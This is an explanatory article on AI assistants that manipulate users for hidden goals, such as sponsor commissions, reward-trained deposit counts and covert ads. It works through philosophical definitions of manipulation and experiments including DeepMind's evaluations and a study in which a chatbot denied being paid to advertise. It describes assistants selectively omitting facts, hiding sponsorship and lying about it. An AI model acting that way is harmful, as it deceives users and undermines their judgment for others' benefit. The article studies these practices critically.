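# Manipulation by AI systems pursuing hidden goals in virtual and physical environments

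## What it means for an AI assistant to have a goal its user does not see

An AI assistant has a hidden goal when what it says or does to a user is shaped by a goal the user doesn't know about and could not easily guess. A company may have written the goal into the assistant's instructions, or the goal may be an unplanned by-product of training. In either case, the assistant can pursue it by manipulating the user, which roughly means influencing them in ways that bypass or weaken their judgment, instead of offering reasons they can weigh, as an honest adviser would.

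In an invented case, a woman with $1,000 in savings asks the assistant in her budgeting app where to put it. The company behind the app has agreed with a fund manager to bring new money into a risky fund, and has instructed the assistant to steer savers toward it without mentioning the agreement. The assistant politely asks what she is saving for, and she says she may need a car within the year. It tells her that her bank account pays less than inflation, that the fund gained 18 percent last year, and that opening an account there takes two minutes. All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out that the fund lost a third of its value the year before that, that such a volatile fund is unsuitable for money she may need soon, and that the company earns a commission on her deposit. She thanks the assistant and puts the whole $1,000 into the fund.

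A fact-checker who read the transcript would find no errors. The problem is which true statements the assistant chose, because the user cannot see why it chose them. If the app had disclosed the commission at the start, she could have discounted the advice as she would a car dealer's. The fund might suit some savers, and she took the recommendation as a sign that it suited her, but the assistant would have recommended it to her either way.

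### The parties behind the conversation

The provider is the company that builds and trains the underlying AI model. The deployer is the company that puts the model to use, in this case the owner of the budgeting app. The fund manager is a paying sponsor, and the woman is the user. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

Providers have their own names for some of these parties. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith name three "principals" whom Claude is to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. OpenAI ranks them in that order,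 so a developer's instruction normally outranks a user's when the two conflict.

The sponsor is on neither list. Its wishes reach the model only through the deployer, and the provider may know no more about the arrangement than the saver does.

### How a goal gets into the assistant

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. Software picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which the provider sets in training, at first by having the model predict the next fragment in enormous quantities of existing writing.

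Before the saver types anything, the deployer's software puts a block of text called the system prompt at the start of the conversation. She normally never sees it. Most system prompts contain harmless details such as the app's name, the tone to take and the topics to avoid. The model receives the system prompt together with her question, and both affect the probability of every word in the reply. One sentence about the fund can therefore bias the whole conversation, including the answers to questions that do not mention funds.

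OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise would not cover the budgeting app, which is another developer's product, even if the app ran on an OpenAI model.

Providers also train models by reward. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training procedure slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The procedure repeats these steps many times. The score can come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

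Suppose the app's owner had written no instruction about the fund, but had trained the assistant with a reward of one point for every deposit. Replies that dwell on last year's gain bring in more deposits than replies that mention the earlier loss, so training makes them more common. The assistant ends up talking much as it would have under the instruction, but anyone who searched the system prompt would find no such instruction. The owner may not have intended this. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach its models behaviour at odds with its published rules, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it astray in new situations.

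An assistant's goal, in this sense, is the outcome toward which an instruction or a score steers its replies. The assistant does not have to want that outcome, and whether a machine can intend it is a separate question.

### Assistants that act

Unlike a chatbot, which gives answers, an agent carries out tasks. The model writes a command instead of a reply, such as one to open a web page or fill in a form. Software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model keeps writing commands until the task is finished. Ortutay (2026) illustrates the difference with email in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a report for the Associated Press. A chatbot helps to draft a message, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's email, work out what its user might want to answer, and send the answer.

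An agent in the budgeting app would have less need to persuade the saver. It could list places to put her $1,000, leave out suitable but dull ones, fill in the fund's application form and ask for her approval at the end. Her approval would be real, but she would not have seen the earlier steps of the search.

Agents also read web pages written by strangers, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways an assistant might come to pursue the wrong objective. Neither the provider nor the deployer would have wanted a goal that came from such instructions.

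Personal agents of this kind reached a mass public in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened it on December 2 to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In one use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses.

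Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an AI assistant called Muse on September 8. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and observed that letting Muse do the shopping would also give Meta more influence over which sellers people come across.

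This puts real businesses close to the position of the fund manager, since they would pay when the agent's user buys. It does not show that Muse favours sellers who pay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the plan on an earnings call, and at the launch Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. The fee gives Meta a motive, which would become a goal of the agent only if it entered the agent's instructions or training. That goal would be hidden only from users who did not know about it, but few shoppers follow earnings calls, so many may not know.

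Many people would be exposed to any such goal. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* reports that more than a billion people were already using AI by October 2025. By the following July, OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, a survey from February 2026, 44 percent of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 24 percent said they ever used Google's Gemini. People also use these systems more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that users in a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

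A deployer can change every later conversation with an AI assistant by editing one system prompt, whereas a fund manager who wanted to corrupt human advisers would have to persuade them one at a time. On a service with a billion users, a hidden goal that altered the choice of one user in a hundred would alter ten million choices.

### Where the concern came from

Long before chatbots, critics of advertising objected to messages that influence people without giving them reasons. People have since made the same objection to recommendation systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. Operators often tune these programs to hold attention, an aim the viewer may neither share nor think about.

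In *The Manipulation Problem*, Louis Rosenberg (2023), of the company Unanimous AI, argued that mass media had weakened people's control over their own beliefs for generations, and that social media had made this worse by aiming campaigns at particular groups. Rosenberg then extended the argument to conversational AI. The "AI manipulation problem" arises when an AI system manipulates a person in real time to reach an influence objective. In the cases Rosenberg feared most, the objective belongs to a third party, such as a corporate sponsor or a state. Conversation lets the system try an approach, register how the person reacts and adjust. Rosenberg likened social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles. Rosenberg already knew the commercial idea, having filed a US patent application on conversational advertising in 2005.

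The paper is a forecast and reports no experiment. Part of the forecast has come true. Rosenberg expected text chatbots to give way to talking digital characters, and in September 2026 Meta announced a feature that lets people converse with Muse through an avatar (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). The most important prediction, that such systems would be highly persuasive in serving someone else's aim, needs to be tested by measurement.

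### How experiments measure influence

The standard tool is the randomised comparison, in which researchers randomly assign each person an assistant. If people chose for themselves, those who picked an app full of risky funds might already like risk, and researchers could learn little about the assistant from their deposits. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in temperament, wealth and everything else, so any later difference between them is due to either the assistant or chance.

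*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first measured each person's attitude, then randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model that steered them without explicit instructions to manipulate, or a model with such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked at behaviour, such as simulated investment decisions.

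King distinguishes efficacy, which is how far the system changes what people believe or do, from propensity, which is how often it uses recognisable manipulative tactics, such as an appeal to fear. The researchers measured propensity by counting these tactics in the transcripts. A system can score high on one and low on the other, because clumsy pressure may fail while a mild omission may work very well.

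Published studies report efficacy in several units. The invented figures below show how the units relate. Each of 400 savers rates their agreement with the statement "this fund is a good place for my savings" from 0 to 100, before and after talking to an assistant. The belief shift is the change in a person's rating.

| | Neutral assistant | Assistant told to fill the fund |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
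| Put their money in the fund | 40 | 100 |
| Share | 20% | 50% |
| Odds | 40 to 160, or 0.25 | 100 to 100, or 1 |
| Average belief shift | +2 | +12 |
| Standard deviation of the shift | 20 | 20 |

The share rises from 20 to 50 percent, a difference of 30 percentage points. Percentage points are the safer unit because the same change could also be reported as a 150 percent rise, since 50 is two and a half times 20. Chance also affects the result. With 200 people in each group, the usual 95 percent margin of error puts the true difference between about 21 and 39 points. With only 20 people in each group and the same shares, the range would be about 2 to 58 points, too wide to tell a small effect from a large one.

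Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, here 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Researchers like this measure because common statistical methods for yes-or-no outcomes produce it directly, but it is easy to misread. Savers in the second group were two and a half times as likely to choose the fund, but a reader who took "four times the odds" to mean "four times as likely" would wrongly expect that 80 percent of them chose it. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 percent gives an odds ratio of about 2.02.

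Effects on ratings are usually expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The instructed assistant moved ratings 10 points more than the neutral one did. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, so the average person who used the instructed assistant shifted further toward the fund than about 69 percent of those who used the neutral one. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a seven-point scale, though studies differ in which group's standard deviation they use.

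The 30 points, the odds ratio and the half a standard deviation all measure how far people moved. An honest assistant could produce the same figures by explaining the merits of a sound fund that the neutral assistant never mentioned.

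## How manipulation differs from persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Honest and manipulative influence can be equally strong, so the difference must lie in how they work. Philosophers have been trying to define that difference since the late 1970s. They agree on easy cases, such as Iago's campaign against Othello. They disagree about whether advice can be manipulative when every statement in it is true, and whether secretly steering someone is manipulative when it leaves them better off. An AI assistant can easily do either.

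### Persuasion and its neighbours

Part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. In the broad sense, it covers every way of changing someone's mind, including pointing a gun at them. In the narrow sense, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum prefer in *Online Manipulation* (2019), it means giving people reasons they can examine for themselves. Persuasion and manipulation are opposites only in the narrow sense.

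In one published example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out later on long evenings, so the team would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way, the team can see what she is doing and refuse, so this is persuasion. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They still know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they gave in. If she has no authority to fire anyone, the threat also involves deception, which means causing a false belief.

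Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation but don't think manipulation requires deception. Someone can win an argument with a partner by bringing up something true but unrelated that the partner feels guilty about. The assistant in the budgeting app told the saver nothing false either. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that anyone who hides an aim misleads people about that aim, which is also deception in a broad sense. On that view, the assistant deceived the saver about its purpose, though not about the fund.

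Nudging is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how options are presented that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. So is registering people as donors unless they opt out, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says greatly increases registrations. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but are less sure about Minnesota's message to taxpayers that 90 percent of residents pay their taxes, which was true but may have concealed its purpose.

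Defenders of nudges point out that some arrangement of options is unavoidable. An assistant, too, has to mention something first and leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) argues that choosing the order on purpose can still be manipulation. It gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

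### Hiding the goal, the method or the influencer

An influencer can hide their goal, method or identity, and can hide any one of these without hiding the other two.

In the saver's case, only the goal was hidden. She knew the app was advising her, and she could read every argument it gave.

A surgeon who openly recommends an operation may hide only how they influence the patient. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to surgery more often when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die. A patient told the survival rate knows who is advising them and what the surgeon wants, but probably doesn't know that the wording is influencing their decision.

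An AI system can hide its identity while being open about its goal and reasons. Suppose a chatbot run by the campaign for a new bus line poses as an ordinary member of a neighbourhood forum, asks people to vote for the line, and gives accurate figures on the line's cost. Readers are wrong only about who is talking to them. In practice, a false identity often hides a goal as well, because people guess at motives from who is speaking.

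A person can know about an attempt to influence them and how it works, yet still miss its effect on their thinking. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) therefore favours a definition of subliminal techniques that covers unawareness of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effect on decisions and beliefs.

Sunstein has objected that nobody can say how much an influencer must reveal. Susser and colleagues think that a government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packs need not also explain the psychology of disgust. People rely on assumptions that are usually right, and most smokers correctly assume that a health authority is trying to frighten them into quitting. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden in the sense that matters, because their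 assumption would be wrong. The budgeting app's influence is hidden in the same way, because people assume that when an adviser asks about their plans, the answer will shape the advice.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators intentionally influence people's decisions without their awareness, or in a way that keeps them from becoming aware. They usually do this by exploiting a weakness, such as insecurity or a bias in judging risk. Tailoring the attempt to one person's weaknesses makes it more effective and more worrying, but manipulation doesn't require it.

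Two examples about a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink show what the definition includes. In the first, friends who want him to drink with them keep putting fine martinis in front of him until he gives in. He knows what they are doing, so by this definition they haven't manipulated him. In the second, friends who know he worries about his weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober. By this definition they have manipulated him, even though the articles are accurate and he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

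A guilt trip is the obvious counterexample. Klenk borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York is too dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels, though her father has hidden nothing from her. Susser and colleagues reply that someone in Janice's position was coerced if she could not resist, and otherwise acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Janice well. She could have gone to New York, so her father didn't coerce her, but saying that he merely gave her bad reasons leaves out that he kept pressing her because it made her feel terrible.

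Klenk also gives a counterexample from advertising. Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them but starts to have doubts anyway.

Another objection is that the hidden-influence account excludes failed attempts. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation took place, although the salesman did just what he would have done to an easier target. Susser and colleagues accept this, saying that "manipulate", like "deceive", implies success. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This meets much of the objection, since one can condemn the salesman's practice whether or not it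 works, but it doesn't resolve Janice's case.

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, manipulation works without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Almost nothing an assistant says would qualify. The saver, for example, did deliberate, and the assistant relied on her doing so. On a looser reading, any non-rational influence counts, so a job applicant who dresses well for an interview would be manipulating the interviewer. In his survey, Noggle considers counting some appeals to emotion as rational, but then one has to say which appeals, and that was the original question. Massimo Renzo avoids the problem by dropping the claim that manipulation bypasses reason. In his view, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to act for reasons to make them respond to those reasons badly. This describes the saver well, since she had to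 reason her way from last year's gain to the deposit.

The trickery account, which Noggle proposed in 1996, is more specific about what goes wrong. It holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. The budgeting assistant did this by drawing the saver's attention to the gain and away from the loss. Philosophers who accept this account disagree about whether the resulting state of mind must actually be faulty or whether the influencer must think it is. The answer would matter for an adviser who sincerely believes the fund is best and leaves out the loss only to make sure the client agrees.

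Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, where the target may see everything accurately and give in anyway. These cases suggest that manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who isn't convinced a drug is needed but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Most authors who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Many kinds of influence also fall between persuasion and coercion, and *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* points out that much of this influence isn't manipulation.

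Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle's recent answer is that both induce a mistake: trickery makes people think or feel wrongly, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because someone who gives up a holiday under pressure from her parents may have reasonably judged that peace with them was worth more.

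Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chooses a method. An action is manipulative if and only if two things are true of the person who does it:

1. They use some method to get the target to do, think or feel something.
2. They disregard whether the method shows the target whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Someone trying to influence another person may well care whether that person has good reasons. A salesman can be convinced that the car suits the customer and still pick his lines only because they sell cars. Klenk first called this way of choosing what to say "carelessness", but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

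This account fits the assistant that earned one point per deposit in training unusually well, because its score did not depend on whether a reply showed savers a good reason to invest. (Whether software can disregard anything, in the sense the definition needs, is part of the question of machine intent.) But the definition is broad. It implies that parents who steer a toddler by whatever works are manipulating the child, and it may also count some coercion as manipulation. Klenk accepts both results, since the definition is not meant to condemn everything it covers.

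Not everyone thinks manipulation can be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features, including exploiting weaknesses and lack of transparency, and that influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. Carroll and colleagues likewise separate four elements used in definitions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and describe the problems with each.

People who test AI systems for manipulation need a working definition before there is a settled one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the nine Google DeepMind studies that King described, uses "persuasion" in the broad sense and treats manipulation as a harmful subset of it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion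 uses facts and sound reasons, and its goals are transparent. An assistant that gives sound reasons to advance a secret goal doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Five test cases

The definitions classify some cases differently. The first two cases are the saver's adviser and Janice's father. In the third, a user already wants to drink less, and a health app secretly tries to make her do so by showing her accurate articles about calories. In the fourth, a chatbot that people use for recipes and homework slips arguments for a tax reform into its answers, and its operator sincerely thinks the arguments are good. In the fifth, a user asks a shopping agent to buy coffee filters, and it orders a sponsor's brand without telling her about the sponsor. She has no opinion about brands before or after the purchase. Some of the verdicts below are debatable.

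| Is it manipulation? | Adviser selects only true facts | Open guilt trip | Hidden goal that benefits the user | Sincere arguments slipped into unrelated talk | Agent silently buys the sponsor's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes | Only if the guilt is misplaced | No | No | No |
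| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Only if anything that worked would have done | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's usage | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |

Janice's father uses a guilt trip to try to keep her home, and he thinks it is appropriate for her to feel guilty. If the influencer's own standards determine which emotions are faulty, he has not tricked her. Klenk counts the case as careless influence, but that definition might not cover a father who dwelt on his fear because he believed it was a real reason for her to stay home, since he would be showing her that reason.

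The recipe chatbot's user can weigh each argument as it comes, but she can't see that somebody has arranged for the arguments to keep coming, all from one side. A single remark like this is little cause for concern. After several weeks of them, she may have judged every argument in favour fairly and still not know how strong the case against is. By then the trickery account would apply as well. Researchers ran an eight-week experiment with a roughly similar chatbot in 2026.

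The coffee filters case isn't manipulation under any account in the table, because the agent changed nothing that the user believed, wanted or decided. Some philosophers do speak of manipulating a situation instead of a person. In a case from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules force her to admit him, so he manipulates her through her situation. She still does something she would otherwise have refused to do, whereas the shopper does nothing differently because the agent does the buying.

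Disloyalty is a better word for what the agent did. It took on a task for one person and carried it out for another, like a broker who accepts a kickback. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of a relationship. The agent violated such terms, but without manipulating anyone. It would be manipulating the shopper if it showed her three brands, put the sponsor's first for undisclosed reasons and asked her to choose, because it would then be secretly shaping her decision.

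### Why hidden influence might be wrong even when it does no damage

The user of the health app drinks less, as she wanted to. If the app has wronged her, the reason can't be that it left her worse off. Susser and colleagues locate the wrong in her autonomy, meaning her capacity to make her own choices for reasons she accepts as her own. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person governs herself in a decision only if she can endorse the influences that shaped it.
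2. She cannot endorse an influence that she does not know of.
3. To interfere with a person's self-government is to wrong her, even if it does no other damage.
4. So hidden influence wrongs her even when it does no other damage.

The first premise requires only that a person be able to give a rough account of why she acted as she did and stand by it, not that she inspect every influence on her. Even so, people never had the chance to endorse much of what shapes them. A girl may grow up hearing that women are better suited to careers other than medicine, and choose another career as a result. Susser and colleagues answer that everyone is at most part author of their own life, and that this kind of social pressure needs a different criticism because nobody is using knowledge of this particular girl to steer her.

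Unplanned influence can take away as much control as manipulation. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes people who find it hard to revise a belief because the posts they see happen to agree with it, though nobody intended that. Perhaps the presence of a manipulator determines who has wronged a person, but not how much control she has lost.

Sarah Buss offers another argument against the first premise. She argues that manipulators leave the power of choice intact because they need their targets to choose. She also argues that a self-governing person would not reject all manipulation, because courtship often depends on it. Noggle's survey suggests replies to both points. False beliefs and pressure can keep people from reaching ends they chose for themselves, even if the choice remains theirs. The saver chose the fund, for example, but she had also chosen to have money for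 a car. And the forms of manipulation that people would willingly accept, as in courtship, may not be wrongful.

The second premise is the weakest as it stands. The first concerned only what a person could endorse on reflection, and the martini lover might well thank his friends when he learns about the articles. So his ignorance at the time does not show that he could never endorse what they did. A defender can reply that being unaware still left him worse off. Carroll and colleagues note that people can't consent to an influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist it if it is unwanted. He was also mistaken about his own evening, since he thought he had come across the articles by chance.

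People can also consent in advance to hidden influence. A drinker might tell an app to keep her sober by whatever tricks work and never to explain them. She would then have endorsed each trick even though it was hidden from her. The premise should therefore be that a person cannot endorse an influence that she neither knows of nor has authorised. Under this amended premise, the budgeting assistant's influence still cannot be endorsed.

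One could object to the third premise by asking what a person has lost if she would have made the same choice anyway. But people care about making choices themselves, not only about the results. Susser and colleagues quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

A harder case is manipulation that supports someone's autonomy. In Noggle's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Few people would condemn the friend. The usual reply is that the wrong is only pro tanto, meaning it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Helping her openly would still have been better.

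Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Such a right is easy to identify when an assistant acts as an adviser, because people who ask for advice are entitled to get it in good faith. It is harder to name a right that the martini lover's friends infringed, and readers who feel that the friends did nothing wrong will find Gibert's view attractive.

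Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only hidden influence. Renzo offers an explanation that covers both hidden and open manipulation. The manipulator takes over a person's own ability to reason and uses it for an end the manipulator has set. This uses the person merely as a means, even when the end is the person's own happiness.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues make this dispute measurable by separating process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it disrespects a person's deliberation and tries to subvert it. It does outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. If the risky fund loses a third of its value just when the saver needs a car, she is about $333 short. If the fund gains instead, she comes out ahead, but the assistant has still done her the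 same process harm.

They use propensity, the count of manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. They call the latter persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because sound reasons may have produced part of the change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Efficacy does not measure damage either, since deliberately inflicting real losses on participants would be unethical. A model that used more manipulative cues was not reliably more effective.

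The condition without explicit instructions to manipulate closely resembles the budgeting app, since the model still had a covert goal and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. If hidden influence is manipulation, then any conversation in that condition that swayed someone was manipulative, even if the researchers counted no cues in it. Counting cues would therefore understate process harm.

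Outcome harm is difficult to judge because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Comparing her with how she was before the conversation doesn't settle this, because people change anyway, and a news service that corrects someone's beliefs has not harmed them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system. For the saver, "without it" could mean without any advice, in which case her money stays in the bank, or with honest advice, which might have led her to a safe account that pays more. Her loss is larger under the second comparison.

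### What depends on the choice of definition

The clearest practical difference between the two views is whether disclosure ends manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling the saver about the commission, clearly and in time, ends it. On Klenk's account, the manipulation could continue, because the assistant could still choose its facts by how many deposits they bring in, and Zaire shows that people who understand an influence can still yield to it. Klenk also worries that if manipulation disappears as soon as people see through it, governments can treat it as a problem of public education, which is often easier than regulating companies.

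Accounts of manipulation can also disagree about open pressure. Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which leaves the driver little time to decide whether to stop for the day. Susser and colleagues argue that this is not obviously manipulative because drivers can see what is happening, though they say it may be objectionable for other reasons. Anyone who counts pressure as manipulation could call it manipulative, and would have to say the same of a chatbot that openly pleads with its user not to leave.

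For assistants with hidden goals, the broad idea of influence that escapes or weakens judgment is still the most useful. It covers both the adviser's selection of facts and the open guilt trip, and it excludes the coffee filters, which can be judged as a breach of trust instead. But like "trickery or pressure", it does not explain what escaping judgment and weakening it have in common.

The definitions also call for different evidence. Showing hidden influence requires finding out what the user knew. Showing trickery requires judging which facts deserved the user's attention, which in the saver's case means knowing about funds and about her plans. A definition that requires damage, such as the European Union's AI Act with its requirement of significant harm, needs proof that a loss occurred or was likely. Showing carelessness requires learning why the assistant produced those replies and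 not others, which a transcript of the conversation may not show.

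## Where hidden goals come from

An assistant can recommend the same fund in the same words for different reasons. The company that deployed it may have instructed it to. A sponsor may have paid for the recommendation. An outsider may have planted text that the assistant treats as guidance. Or training may have rewarded whatever kept deposits coming in, without anyone deciding that the assistant should push the fund. These origins overlap, because a sponsor usually pays the deployer to instruct the assistant. They differ in who knows about the goal and what it would take to remove it.

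### The deployer's instruction

The budgeting app's goal came from a sentence in the system prompt, and providers train their models to follow such instructions. Adding or removing one requires no further training, so a new goal can take effect in the next conversation and be gone an hour later. In May 2025, one unauthorised edit to its system prompt made xAI's chatbot Grok bring up South African politics in answers to unrelated questions.

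Models follow deployers' instructions because doing so is usually right. A bank wants its chatbot to discuss the bank's own accounts, and a language school wants its tutor to stay in French. An instruction to mention a particular fund whenever someone asks about saving looks much like these. It gives no sign that the fund is wrong for some of the people who will ask, or that the company earns a commission. A deployer can therefore give an assistant a hidden goal without writing anything that looks sinister, and perhaps without thinking of it as a hidden goal.

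### The sponsor's payment

A sponsor normally can't write in the system prompt, so it pays someone who can. At the University of Michigan, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a working version of this arrangement. Their chatbot looked like ChatGPT and ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, which the researchers did not retrain. It produced an advertisement in four steps:

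1. A language model assigned the conversation to one of 25 broad topics and then to one of 576 narrower ones.
2. It drew up a profile of the user's likely age, occupation, interests and personality from the chat history.
3. The software picked one of ten products listed under the topic at random, in imitation of an auction among advertisers.
4. Hidden instructions told the model to work that product subtly into its answer.

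When the researchers ran the system on 1,000 real ChatGPT requests, the chosen product appeared in 433 of the answers. The software chose products at random, so a mention did not indicate quality, but users had no way of knowing that. In an example from Tang and Shin (2026), *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, someone asks for a diet and exercise plan, and the chatbot suggests a particular calorie-tracking app as if the suggestion were impartial.

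The researchers then recruited 200 adults in the United States, of whom 179 completed the study properly. Participants were told that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person did three set tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, followed by a task of their own choice, and then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about 30 people to each of six groups. For each of the two models, one group saw no ads, one saw unlabelled ads, and one saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer.

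Depending on the group, between 67 and 88 percent of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers. Fewer realised that these were ads. One participant thought the chatbot had named LinkedIn and Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy, and some mistook the product links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" label missed it. The preprint reports that 29 people never noticed the label and four clicked on it. The slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back* by Tang, Sun and colleagues, report that 51.7 percent noticed it and two people clicked on it.

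People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more helpful and more credible than people who used it without ads did. They also viewed the products about 19 percent more favourably than any other group did. After advertising came up in the questionnaire, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

These ratings come from small groups and a single session of about half an hour, and the study did not measure whether anyone bought anything. The chatbot also advertised wherever a product was remotely relevant, which a commercial service might avoid. The ratings may have been higher partly because an answer that names a specific app can feel more useful than one that mentions apps in general. The finding that participants missed ads is more reliable, because people who miss ads this frequent will probably miss rarer ones too.

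Participants could not reliably find out about the ads by asking the chatbot. Roughly 18 participants questioned it about the ads, far more than clicked on the label. One complained, "I asked if it was being paid to advertise and it said no". GPT-4o usually dropped the ads when a user objected, while GPT-3.5 often kept showing them.

### How assistants label advertising in late 2026

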